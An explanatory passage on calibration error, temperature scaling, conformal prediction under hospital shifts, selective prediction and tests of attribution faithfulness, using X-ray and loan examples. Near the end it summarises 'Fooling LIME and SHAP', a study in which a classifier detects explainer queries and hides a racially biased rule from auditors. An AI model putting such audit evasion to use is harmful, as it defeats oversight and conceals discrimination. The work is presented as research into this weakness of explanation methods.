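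ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*n*) · |*f*ᵦ − *s*ᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of cases in bin *b*, *n* is the total number of cases, *f*ᵦ is the frequency in the bin and *s*ᵦ is its average score. If the bin with the gap of 0.18 holds a tenth of all cases and the other bins are perfect, the ECE is 0.018, which looks excellent even though the model is badly wrong about the patients it scores as most likely to be ill. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues therefore also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin.

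The ECE also depends on how the scores are binned. Suppose 500 films score 0.85 and 95% of them are positive, while another 500 score 0.95 and 85% are positive. If all the films share one bin, the average score and the frequency of positives are both 0.90, so the gap is zero. If each group has its own bin, both gaps are 0.10. Very narrow bins may hold so few films that chance alone creates gaps. In bins of ten films scored 0.9, even a perfectly calibrated model has an average gap of about 0.07. An ECE therefore means little without the number of bins and cases. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) repeats its analysis with several versions of the ECE and with two measures that need no bins, including the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for positive, 0 for negative).

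Good calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. If 30% of films show a pneumothorax, a model that gives every film a score of 0.30 has an expected calibration error of zero but cannot distinguish patients with a pneumothorax from those without one.

### Recalibration and its limits

Guo and colleagues typically found expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 4% to 10% in the image and text networks of their time. They suspect that the networks' large size is part of the cause. Once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, training can still reduce the loss by pushing the scores towards 0 and 1. In one network, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse.

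*On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) describes temperature scaling as arguably the most common remedy. This method divides every logit by one number, the temperature *T*. A *T* above 1 pulls the scores towards 0.5. In the example, a score of 0.9 has a logit of 2.20 and a score of 0.72 has a logit of 0.94, so a *T* of 2.33 would close the gap. But the same *T* applies to every bin, so practitioners choose the value that best fits all the held-out cases, which may leave gaps in some bins. On a benchmark of photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the ECE of one of Guo and colleagues' networks from 16.5% to 1.3%.

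Guo and colleagues note that temperature scaling leaves the decisions unchanged, because the largest logit stays the largest. With two classes, this holds for a threshold of 0.5. If a hospital uses a threshold of 0.25, scaling that raises a film's score from 0.20 to 0.36 flips the decision, unless the hospital converts the threshold too.

A temperature fitted in one setting may be wrong in another. Suppose half the films in the archive show a pneumothorax, and a score of 0.9 there means a 90% chance of pneumothorax. In an emergency department where only one film in ten shows a pneumothorax, the same score means a 50% chance, even if diseased and healthy films look exactly as they did in the archive. This is because the odds of disease before seeing the film are nine times lower, which makes the odds after seeing it nine times lower too.

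Calibration can also differ between groups within one site. Suppose a bank's model gives each of 1,000 applicants a 0.8 chance of repaying, and 800 repay. Of the 500 salaried applicants, 450 repay, compared with 350 of the 500 who are self-employed. The score matches the overall repayment rate, but it is 0.1 too low for salaried applicants and 0.1 too high for self-employed ones. The bank would only find this out by checking each group separately.

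Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, compared patients from six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. The more the patients at two hospitals differed, the worse a model developed at one was calibrated at the other. The rank correlation was 0.61 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. Bertsimas and colleagues conclude that success in one outside test does not guarantee success in the next, because the test hospital may have resembled the one where the model was developed. The comparisons reuse the same six hospitals, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

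Perfect results on internal test data can also fail to carry over to other patients. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), five models for chronic kidney disease ranked every internal test case correctly, and recalibration reduced the ECE to 0.000. The calibration did not hold on 100 patients from another source. This sample was a stress test, too small to show how large the error would be in a clinic.

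### High scores without robustness

Temperature scaling also shows why a score cannot measure robustness. Dividing all the logits by 2.33 shrinks a film's margin and the effect of every perturbation by the same factor. The scores change, but the same perturbations still flip the decisions. Robustness depends on the size of the margin relative to the shift a perturbation can cause, which a certified radius measures.

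In the linear X-ray model, changing every pixel by 0.007 flips the classification of a film that scored 0.97. A change of 0.014 lowers the score to 0.03, so the model is as confident in the opposite answer as it was in the original. Real networks behave similarly. When adversarial examples fooled Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier, its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%.

All four combinations of confidence and robustness are possible:

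| | Robust | Not robust |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident** | The drain model gives a film with both signs 0.88, and light noise hides neither the drain nor the decision | The linear model gives a film 0.97, and a change of under two grey levels per pixel flips it |
| **Not confident** | A loan model that uses only home ownership gives every owner 0.55, whatever their salary | A film scores 0.51, and a slightly different exposure flips it |

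Confidence can also be high on inputs unlike anything in the training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks, a very common kind whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the differences between the logits grow in proportion to the input, and the top class's score approaches 1. With two classes, for example, a logit difference of 0.5 gives a score of 0.62. If the difference grows in proportion to the input, making the input ten times as large raises the score to 0.993.

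The result holds for almost every starting input, under the mild condition that no two classes have identical weights in the final region. Temperature scaling does not prevent it, since at a temperature of 2 the input only has to move about twice as far to reach the same score. Rejecting cases with low scores doesn't help either, because these scores are high.

Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. The values in loan applications often have no such limit. If someone enters a salary in cents instead of euros, it is a hundred times too large, and a network may assign almost full confidence to its decision about an applicant unlike anyone in its training data. A range check on the form would catch this mistake. Hein and colleagues tested a more general remedy on image networks, training them to give all classes equal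 scores on noise images. This greatly reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated pictures, with little loss of accuracy. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes far from the training data.

### Conformal prediction

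Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers that contains the true class at a chosen rate. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed it over decades, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). It needs no assumptions about the model and, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) puts it, only "minimal assumptions on the distribution of the data". The usual version works like this:

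1. Set aside labelled cases that played no part in training, here 100.
2. Give each one a nonconformity score, which is higher the worse the true class fits the model's output. A simple choice is 1 minus the model's score for the true class.
3. Choose an error rate α, here 10%, and calculate the rank *r* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With *n* = 100 this is 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, so *r* = 91.
4. Take the 91st smallest nonconformity score as the threshold *q*. Suppose it is 0.65.
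5. For a new case, output every class whose nonconformity score is at most *q*. Here that means every class with a model score of at least 0.35.

A film with a pneumothorax score of 0.88 gets the set {pneumothorax}, because "healthy" scores only 0.12. A film with a score of 0.55 gets both classes. If *q* were 0.30, the second film would get an empty set, because neither class reaches 0.70.

The proof assumes that the 100 calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new case's nonconformity score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 101. The probability that its rank is at most 91 is 91/101, or 90.1%. Using the 90th smallest calibration score as the threshold would give only 89.1%, just below the target.

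If the cases are exchangeable, the set is therefore guaranteed to contain the true class with a probability of at least 90%. That probability is an average over new cases and over possible calibration samples, but a hospital has only one calibration sample. If that sample has 100 cases, the long-run coverage, which is the share of sets that contain the true class, typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. With 1,000 cases, it differs by about one point. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) also warns that coverage can fall below the stated level in deployment.

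The guarantee also does not apply to each individual patient. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives the example of a skin clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. Coverage of 92% for white patients and 62% for black patients would still meet a 90% target. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) describes proofs that, when the prediction is a number, a method can guarantee coverage for every individual case without further assumptions only if its intervals have infinite expected length.

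*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in intensive care records from 82 hospitals, one model's prediction sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% of patients overall but only 16.1% of those who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so a procedure that always predicted survival would have come close to the 90% target. Calibrating by both outcome and predicted risk raised coverage of the deaths to 90.8%, but 63.7% of patients then got the set {survives, dies}, which is no use to a doctor because it rules out neither outcome.

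This trade-off is common. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports that several methods improve coverage in sensitive groups by producing much larger prediction sets. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of Alzheimer's disease, finds that coverage for high-risk groups can fall short under either a shared threshold or separate ones. A single threshold for everyone fails groups in which large errors are more common, while a separate threshold for each group is unreliable where the group has few calibration cases.

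### Coverage in a different hospital

The guarantee also lapses when new cases come from a different source. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* (Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi, 2026) applies the nonconformity score from the example above to grading diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale. With a 90% target, one network's coverage was 90.5% on images from the original dataset but 65.7% on images from another Indian clinic, and only 30.2% for severe disease at that clinic. Severe cases made up about 5% of the training images and 18% of the new ones, and the cameras also differed. The 30.2% figure is rough because there were only 84 severe cases, but it is far below the target.

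Hasan and colleagues raised coverage of severe disease to 71.0% by allowing only sets of neighbouring grades, though the average set grew from 1.39 to 1.87 grades. In a further test with another kind of network, coverage fell on the outside datasets but the ECE did not consistently rise, so the ECE would not have been a reliable sign of the drop in coverage.

Recalibrating on local cases usually restores coverage, because the calibration cases and the new ones then come from the same place. Mehrtens and colleagues did this with 1,000 tissue images from new clinics. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports coverage of 90.2% against a 90% target after recalibration on 1,000 outside cases. But good coverage may come with very vague answers. For one network in *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis*, recalibration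 on a tenth of the new site's retinal scans raised coverage from 85.4% to 95.7%, while the share of scans with a single answer fell from 70.1% to 26.0%.

Correcting for the shift without local labels is harder. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* applied four conformal methods to pancreatic cancers from a different group of patients, with a target of 95%. None got much above 85%, and the method that explicitly corrected for the difference between the groups did no better than the same method without the correction.

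Even when coverage is good, conformal prediction sets may not match expert opinion. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared such sets with the labels that several experts gave the same cervical cells. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included classes that the experts thought unlikely.

### Passing uncertain cases to a person

In selective prediction, the model decides only the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. The risk-coverage curve measures how well this works. "Coverage" here has a different meaning from the one in conformal prediction: it is the share of cases that the model decides. Risk is the error rate among those cases. An invented model might give these results on 1,000 films:

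| Confidence required | Films the model decides | Errors | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.80 | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 10 | 2% |

If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the error rate on the films the model kept would stay at about 10% no matter how many it passed to a person. The risk-coverage curve depends only on how confidence ranks the cases, so temperature scaling doesn't change it when there are two classes. A badly calibrated model can therefore be good at selective prediction. The curve doesn't include mistakes made by the person who takes over the remaining cases, so a hospital also needs the combined error rate of the model and that person.

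The low-risk end of the curve is the least certain because few cases remain there. If the model makes ten errors in 500 cases, the observed risk is 2%, but the true risk could be about 3.4%. Mehrtens and colleagues tested a method that guarantees a minimum accuracy with a chosen probability. They found that the guaranteed accuracy eventually drops as the model rejects more cases, and that more calibration images allow higher guarantees.

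Mehrtens and colleagues also object to a popular shortcut, in which the model decides a case whenever its conformal set contains exactly one class. The blood cell study does something similar by sending empty sets and sets with several classes to a pathologist. Referring those cases is sensible, but conformal prediction guarantees nothing about the ones that remain. Mehrtens and colleagues give an example with two classes in which 90% of the sets contain both classes and 10% contain only the wrong one. Coverage is exactly 90%, but every set with one class is wrong.

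Selective prediction catches an error only if something in the model's calculation counts against the wrong answer. The drain model's confidence is 0.88 for healthy patients and for those with both signs, but only 0.73 for the two kinds of film it gets wrong. A rule that withholds a decision whenever confidence is below 0.80 would send exactly those films to a radiologist. If the model had instead ignored the lung's edge, with a logit of −2 + 4·*D*, an untreated collapse would get the same score as a healthy lung, 0.12. The model would then misclassify the collapse with a confidence of 0.88, and the rule would not catch the error.

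### Explaining the uncertainty itself

A doctor who gets an uncertain prediction may want to know whether the case is ambiguous or the model had too little training data on similar patients. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. More or better data can reduce only the epistemic kind.

*ConformaDecompose* (Yapicioglu, Aksoy and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer for models that predict a number. For these models, conformal prediction gives an interval whose width depends on the errors in all the calibration cases, including those unlike the case at hand. ConformaDecompose groups the calibration cases by their features, the model's predictions for them and how unstable those predictions are. It then reduces the weight of the least similar groups step by step, keeping a step only if the interval does not get wider. The share of the original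 width removed this way is the part of the uncertainty that the method attributes to dissimilar calibration cases.

For a seven-year-old used car listed at about $40,300, the interval shrank by 6.4%, from $4,855 to $4,545. Very old cars with high mileage had contributed most to the excess width. A lender or a hospital could use such a result to decide which cases to collect next.

The 6.4% figure came from dividing the calibration cases into four groups. With six groups it was 23.2%, and with eight it was 18.8%, so the explanation depends heavily on an arbitrary choice. The rule for keeping a step also limits the method to showing that an interval was too wide. If a car belongs to a group that is unusually hard to price, its interval should perhaps be wider, and ConformaDecompose would not reveal this. Yapicioglu and colleagues present the method as a diagnosis and claim no coverage guarantee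 for the narrower intervals.

Feature attributions may help predict which models will lose coverage. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight supply chain classification tasks before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Although all eight went through the same disruption, their coverage fell by anywhere from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points. Lee used Shapley values to measure how much of each model's total attribution belonged to its most important feature. The higher this share, the more coverage the model tended to lose, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Across 16 tasks in nine fields, the correlation was 0.85.

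Standard tests for distribution shift found a shift in all eight tasks but did not identify which models would fail. Lenders who rely on one of these tests, the population stability index, which is standard in credit scoring, may be missing the same problem. Lee's own measure does not reliably predict failure either. One model with 43% of its attribution on a single feature lost almost no coverage, and the link between concentrated attribution and lost coverage was much weaker for random forests and neural networks than for the boosted decision trees in the main study. Still, the measure gives a lender or hospital a reason to check which features a model relies on before trusting its reported confidence.

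## Testing whether the explanation describes what the model does

Lee's measure, like most checks of what a model relies on, assumes that the attributions are faithful. Their faithfulness depends partly on how a method computes them, and the common methods compute quite different things.

### How attribution methods compute their numbers

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes as one feature increases and the others stay fixed. In the pneumothorax miniature, *z* = −2 + 1·*L* + 3·*D*, the gradient of the logit is 1 for the lung's edge and 3 for the drain. The drain's gradient is 3 even on a film without a drain, because a gradient measures sensitivity, not contribution. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value, here 0, gives the drain a contribution of 0. Gradients of the score also shrink as the score nears 0 or 1. The drain's gradient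 is 0.31 at a score of 0.88 but only 0.003 at 0.999, so a decisive feature can look unimportant just because the model's confidence is high.

Grad-CAM, a common method for image networks, works on the network's internal feature maps instead of its pixels. A feature map is a coarse grid, often 7 × 7, that records how strongly one learned pattern is present in each part of the image. Grad-CAM gives each map *k* a weight, the average gradient of the logit over the map's *m* cells, then adds up the weighted maps and keeps only positive totals:

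*α*ₖ = (1/*m*) Σᵢ ∂*z*/∂*A*ₖᵢ

*M*ᵢ = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ*A*ₖᵢ)

Here *A*ₖᵢ is the strength of pattern *k* in cell *i*, and *M*ᵢ is the brightness of that cell in the saliency map. If the pattern for bright tubes has weight 0.6 and the pattern for rib texture has weight −0.2, a cell with strengths 2 and 1 gets 1.0. A cell with strengths 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which Grad-CAM shows as 0. On a film of 224 × 224 pixels, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, so one bright cell may contain both the lung's edge and the drain.

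LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. It makes many copies of the input with some features removed or replaced, runs the model *f* on them, and fits a weighted sum *g* to the results. The fit minimises

Σ π(*c*) · (*f*(*c*) − *g*(*c*))² + Ω(*g*), with *g*(*c*) = *w*₀ + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ

The first sum runs over the copies *c*, and *c*ᵢ is 1 if the copy keeps feature *i* and 0 if not. The factor π(*c*) gives more influence to copies close to the original, and Ω(*g*) penalises sums that use many features. The weights *w*ᵢ are the attributions. The film with both signs has four possible copies, with scores of 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88. Without the penalty, LIME fits these scores exactly by giving the lung's edge a weight of 0.15 and the drain a weight of 0.61. When features interact strongly, no weighted sum fits well, and the attributions then depend on π, which the user chooses.

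For Shapley values, let *v*(*S*) be the model's average output when the features in a set *S* keep their values and the rest vary. With *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in it. In other words, one reveals the features one at a time in random order and takes the average change at the moment feature *i* appears. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so SHAP, the most popular program for this, usually estimates the values.

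*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes Shapley values as the only attributions with four properties:

- they add up to the difference between the output and the average output;
- features that contribute equally get equal values;
- a feature that never changes the output gets zero;
- the values for a sum of two models are the sums of the values for each.

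The third property depends on how the hidden features vary. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a film shows a drain and 0 otherwise, and half the films in an archive show both a drain and the lung's edge, while the other half show neither. If the hidden features vary independently of the revealed ones, the drain gets 0.5 and the lung's edge gets 0. If they vary only as they do in films that match the revealed features, each gets 0.25, because a visible lung's edge implies a drain, even though the model ignores the edge. *We need to explain our explanations* concludes from such cases that a feature's importance depends in part on choices made when computing the explanation, and so is not an intrinsic property of the model and the case.

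### A deciding feature with a Shapley value of zero

A Shapley value can be far from what a reader would expect, even when the hidden features vary independently. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features, each 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. When feature 1 is 0, the output is −1/2 if feature 2 is 0 and 3/2 if feature 2 is 1.

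The case to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1. Changing feature 2 leaves the output at 1, while changing feature 1 moves it to 3/2. Only feature 1 can change the output from here. If all four inputs are equally likely, the averages are:

| Features held at 1 | Average output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 3/4 |
| Feature 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 5/4 |
| Both | 1 |

There are two orders in which to reveal the features, each with weight 1/2:

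*φ*₁ = ½(1 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 5/4) = 1/8 − 1/8 = 0

*φ*₂ = ½(5/4 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 1) = 1/4

Feature 1 raises the average when it comes first and lowers it by the same amount when it comes second, so its score is exactly zero. The two effects no longer cancel if feature 2 is 1 in only a quarter of inputs. Feature 1 then gets 0.125 and feature 2 gets 0.375, so the wrong feature still scores higher. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) derive the same pattern for a family of such models, also assuming that all inputs are equally likely.

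A common check would not catch the problem, because it tests whether the attributions add up to the difference between the output and a reference output. Here they do, since 0 + 1/4 = 1 − 3/4. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this check and notes that methods built to satisfy it pass trivially.

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the values answer a different question, namely how to divide the gap between this output and the average output among the features. Feature 2 affects that gap, since someone who learns only that feature 2 is 1 should raise their estimate of the output from 3/4 to 5/4. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) cites work that similarly interprets each term of the formula as a measure of how far a feature suffices relative to a particular set of other features. The example also breaks none of the four properties,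 because feature 2 changes the output when feature 1 is 0. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers this defence and expresses doubt that the values could have any meaning that would not mislead a decision-maker. It notes that in an influential early account, any feature with no influence on the prediction was supposed to receive a contribution of zero.

The defence seems right about the mathematics. But a refused borrower usually wants to know what would change the decision, and a ranking by Shapley value can hide that. In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender's notice to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered, but it doesn't prescribe a method for choosing among them. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine a procedure, from researchers at the bank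 Wells Fargo, that picks the factors with the largest Shapley values. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the logit of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 on their own and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

The procedure assigns 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries instead. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the logit by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that ranking factors by the effect of a single correction does not always work. If the penalty applied when *either* of two factors was bad, and both were, correcting only one would achieve nothing, so neither would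 be listed.

Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the formula but changing *v*. Their *v*(*S*) is 1 if fixing the features in *S* guarantees the output whatever values the other features take, and 0 otherwise. Abductive explanations use the same idea. In the example, feature 1 alone guarantees the output and feature 2 alone does not, so their values become 1 and 0.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the top features under this definition with SHAP's on 11 datasets, scoring agreement from 0 to 1. Average agreement ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a set of flower measurements. They summarise this as "essentially no correlation", which is too strong for the flowers. Disagreement also doesn't show which ranking is better. The corrected values are never negative, so they cannot show that a feature counted against the decision. For complex models, the program checks the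 guarantee only on a sample of inputs.

### Randomizing the weights

Nobody can work out the right attributions for a deep network by hand, so researchers test the methods indirectly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes the easiest test to run, which is to replace the model's trained weights with random ones, either all together or one layer at a time, and compare the explanations before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing about pneumothorax, so if its saliency map looks the same as the trained network's, the map cannot be showing what the trained network learned.

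*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that some popular methods failed because their maps did not depend on the model's weights. It names guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. Such a failure is easy to miss by eye. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) gives the example of an edge detector, whose maps look coherent but have nothing to do with the decision. On a chest X-ray, it would trace the ribs, the lung's edge and the drain, whatever the model. Adebayo and colleagues' companion test trains a second model on the same images with shuffled labels. A useful explanation should look different for the second model than for the first.

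An explanation method can fail a sanity check partly because of the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation passed a modified test in which each image contained several objects but only one determined the label. A likely reason is that when a single object fills the image, almost any map will highlight it, including one from a random network.

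Passing this test is weak evidence that an explanation describes what the model does, because it shows only that the explanation depends on the weights in some way. A method could swap the attributions in the miniature example, giving the lung's edge 3 and the drain 1. It would pass because its output would change whenever the weights changed, but it would mislead radiologists about which feature the model relied on more.

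### Deleting what the explanation calls important

A deletion test would catch the swap. The tester removes the features that an explanation calls important and sees how far the score falls. Shanklin and colleagues give the usual definitions for a set of features *R* and a score *s*:

comprehensiveness = *s*(everything) − *s*(everything except *R*)

sufficiency = *s*(everything) − *s*(*R* alone)

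A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. For the film with both signs, an explanation that names the drain has a comprehensiveness of 0.88 − 0.27 = 0.61 and a sufficiency of 0.88 − 0.73 = 0.15. An explanation that names the lung's edge has a comprehensiveness of 0.15 and a sufficiency of 0.61, so the drain is the more faithful explanation by both measures.

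Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can also disagree. For example, a model might give a film 0.9 if it shows either sign and 0.1 if it shows neither. On a film with both, the drain alone keeps the score at 0.9, so its sufficiency is perfect. But removing the drain also leaves the score at 0.9, so its comprehensiveness is zero. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that neither is the true measure of faithfulness, and that the right choice depends on what people will take the explanation to mean.

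For images, the tester usually removes patches in order of importance and plots the model's confidence as they go. The smaller the area under the curve, the better the map. In an insertion test, which starts from an empty image and restores the most important patches first, a larger area is better. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran both on seven methods with a network that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or without a lesion. They removed patches in several ways, including painting them black, filling them with the lowest intensity in the scan, and dropping them from the network's computation so that it never processed them. Some of the deletion results, where lower is better, were:

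| Saliency map | Black | Lowest intensity | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black patches, no method did clearly better than a random order, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, did slightly worse. Black was far outside the range of intensities in the test scans, so the patches probably disrupted the network's output wherever they were placed. When the network never processed the patches, the best two methods beat the random order by 0.176. Grad-CAM also did best on insertion, scoring 0.637 against 0.505 for the random order.

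These figures come from 116 test scans and one network, which classified only 57% of them correctly. A map can describe a poor model faithfully, but the ranking of methods may not hold for a better one. The study also gives a reason not to judge maps by eye. In the malignant case that Poolpol and colleagues show, all the standard maps from gradient-based methods highlighted the lesion, but the methods' deletion scores differed widely.

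The replacement value matters even for the simplest models. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that for a linear model, ranking pixels by gradient times value is optimal if deletion sets pixels to zero, while ranking by the plain gradient is optimal if deletion adds uniform noise. For example, setting a pixel of weight 1 and value 0.9 to zero changes the logit by 0.9, while doing the same to a pixel of weight 2 and value 0.1 changes it by 0.2. Adding noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the logit by 0.5 and 1.0 on average, which reverses the order. When Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 methods on a network for photographs, the deletion ranking varied widely with the replacement. Insertion rankings looked steadier, but 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything the network normally handles.

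Deletion tests also measure only the model's output. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) warns that an altered image can lead to the expected output through a different internal computation. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) instead intervened inside a language model, directly changing each of 116 internal features and comparing the effect with SHAP's estimate of that feature's importance. The correlation was only about 0.26 to 0.28, and SHAP did not reliably indicate whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

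### Retraining, and planting a known cause

Black patches may lower a network's performance because its training images contained none. One remedy is a retraining test, in which the tester removes the supposedly important features from the training data as well, trains a new network, and measures how much performance falls. Poolpol and colleagues report that when Hooker and colleagues did this in 2019, several attribution methods did little better than a random ranking.

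The retrained model may rely on different features from the original. If a hospital erased the drain from every film in its archive and trained again, the new model might learn to find the lung's edge and do almost as well. The small fall in performance would make the drain look unimportant, even though the old model had relied on it heavily. Retraining therefore tests whether a feature carries information that the rest of the data cannot replace. This helps when choosing which data to collect, but it doesn't establish what the model in use is doing.

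In the remaining test, researchers build a task where they know the right explanation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used images that contained both a shape and a digit, and trained one model to name the shape and another to name the digit. The maps correctly highlighted whichever object determined the label. Researchers have to make sure that nothing else in the image predicts the label and that the model learned the intended rule. They also plant artefacts to see whether an explanation exposes them. The results may not carry over to real cases, since a method that finds a digit on a plain background may miss a faint texture in a lung.

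Passing one of these tests is not enough, because each misses faults that another would reveal. The swapped attributions pass weight randomization, and only deletion exposes them. An edge detector could do well on deletion, since the evidence for a class is often at the edges of objects, but it fails weight randomization. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) therefore adds weight randomization to its other tests, noting that a method can score well on deletion and on locating the object even when its explanations are largely independent of the model.

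A hospital can run weight randomization and deletion on its own model, removing patches in more than one way, and distrust any map whose deletion result depends on how the patches are removed. It doesn't have to give up on attributions until someone perfects them, a position that Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* calls "explainability perfectionism".

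### Inputs unlike any real case

LIME, SHAP and most deletion tests query the model on inputs that would not come from any real patient or borrower, such as an X-ray with grey squares on it. Suppose a loan model gives an applicant a 0.80 chance of repaying. LIME replaces the applicant's salary with the average salary, and the score rises to 0.99. But when testers alter many real applications this way, only 80% of the applicants who then score 0.99 actually repaid. The 0.19 increase is therefore entirely due to the model's overconfidence on altered applications, though it makes the salary appear to have lowered the applicant's score.

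Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) measured this kind of miscalibration in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*. They replaced varying shares of the features with their averages and recorded the worst calibration error at any share, where zero is perfect. For one network on credit data, the worst error was 0.476. Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on unaltered cases, raised it to 0.596. Their method, ReCalX, fits a separate temperature for each level of alteration and reduced the error to 0.053. For a second network on the same data, it reduced the worst error by only 7%.

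Decker and colleagues also prove that miscalibration distorts feature importance. They measure the importance of a set of features by how much it improves the model's predictions over a baseline with every feature replaced. Apart from a term for that baseline, this importance equals the information that the model's output carries about the label when the model has only those features, minus the calibration error. Their theorem about individual explanations is much weaker. At 95% confidence, its upper bound on the average squared error per feature is at least 4.9, but that error can never exceed 4 because two Shapley values for a score between 0 and 1 differ by at most 2.

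In a retraining test on electricity data, removing the three features that ReCalX ranked highest raised the loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the top three in the original ranking. This is good evidence that recalibration helps find informative features, but weaker evidence of faithfulness, partly because retraining tests the data more than the model. If the original model gives the altered application 0.99, an attribution of −0.19 describes its behaviour correctly. The recalibrated explanation describes an adjusted model that makes the same decisions.

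A dishonest developer can exploit the same gap between real and altered inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagine a company that wants to deploy a discriminatory classifier and expects an auditor to examine it with these methods. They showed that LIME's altered copies differ noticeably from real cases, so a second classifier can learn to tell them apart. The company then combines the parts:

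1. If the input looks real, apply the discriminatory rule.
2. If it looks like an altered copy, apply a harmless rule based on features unrelated to race or any other protected trait.

A classifier can apply a discriminatory rule to real people and a harmless rule to nearly every query from LIME or SHAP, so the explanation describes the harmless rule. Slack and colleagues built such classifiers on several datasets, including credit records and COMPAS data on 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Both methods produced innocent-looking explanations for classifiers that were extremely biased by race, though the technique worked better against LIME than against SHAP.

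The attack takes deliberate effort, so it provides little evidence about explanations of honestly built models. It matters most where the company under audit also controls the model. The classifier must discriminate on real cases to serve its purpose, so an auditor can expose the bias without any explanation method, simply by comparing its decisions for real defendants of different races with similar records.

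### Suppressor variables

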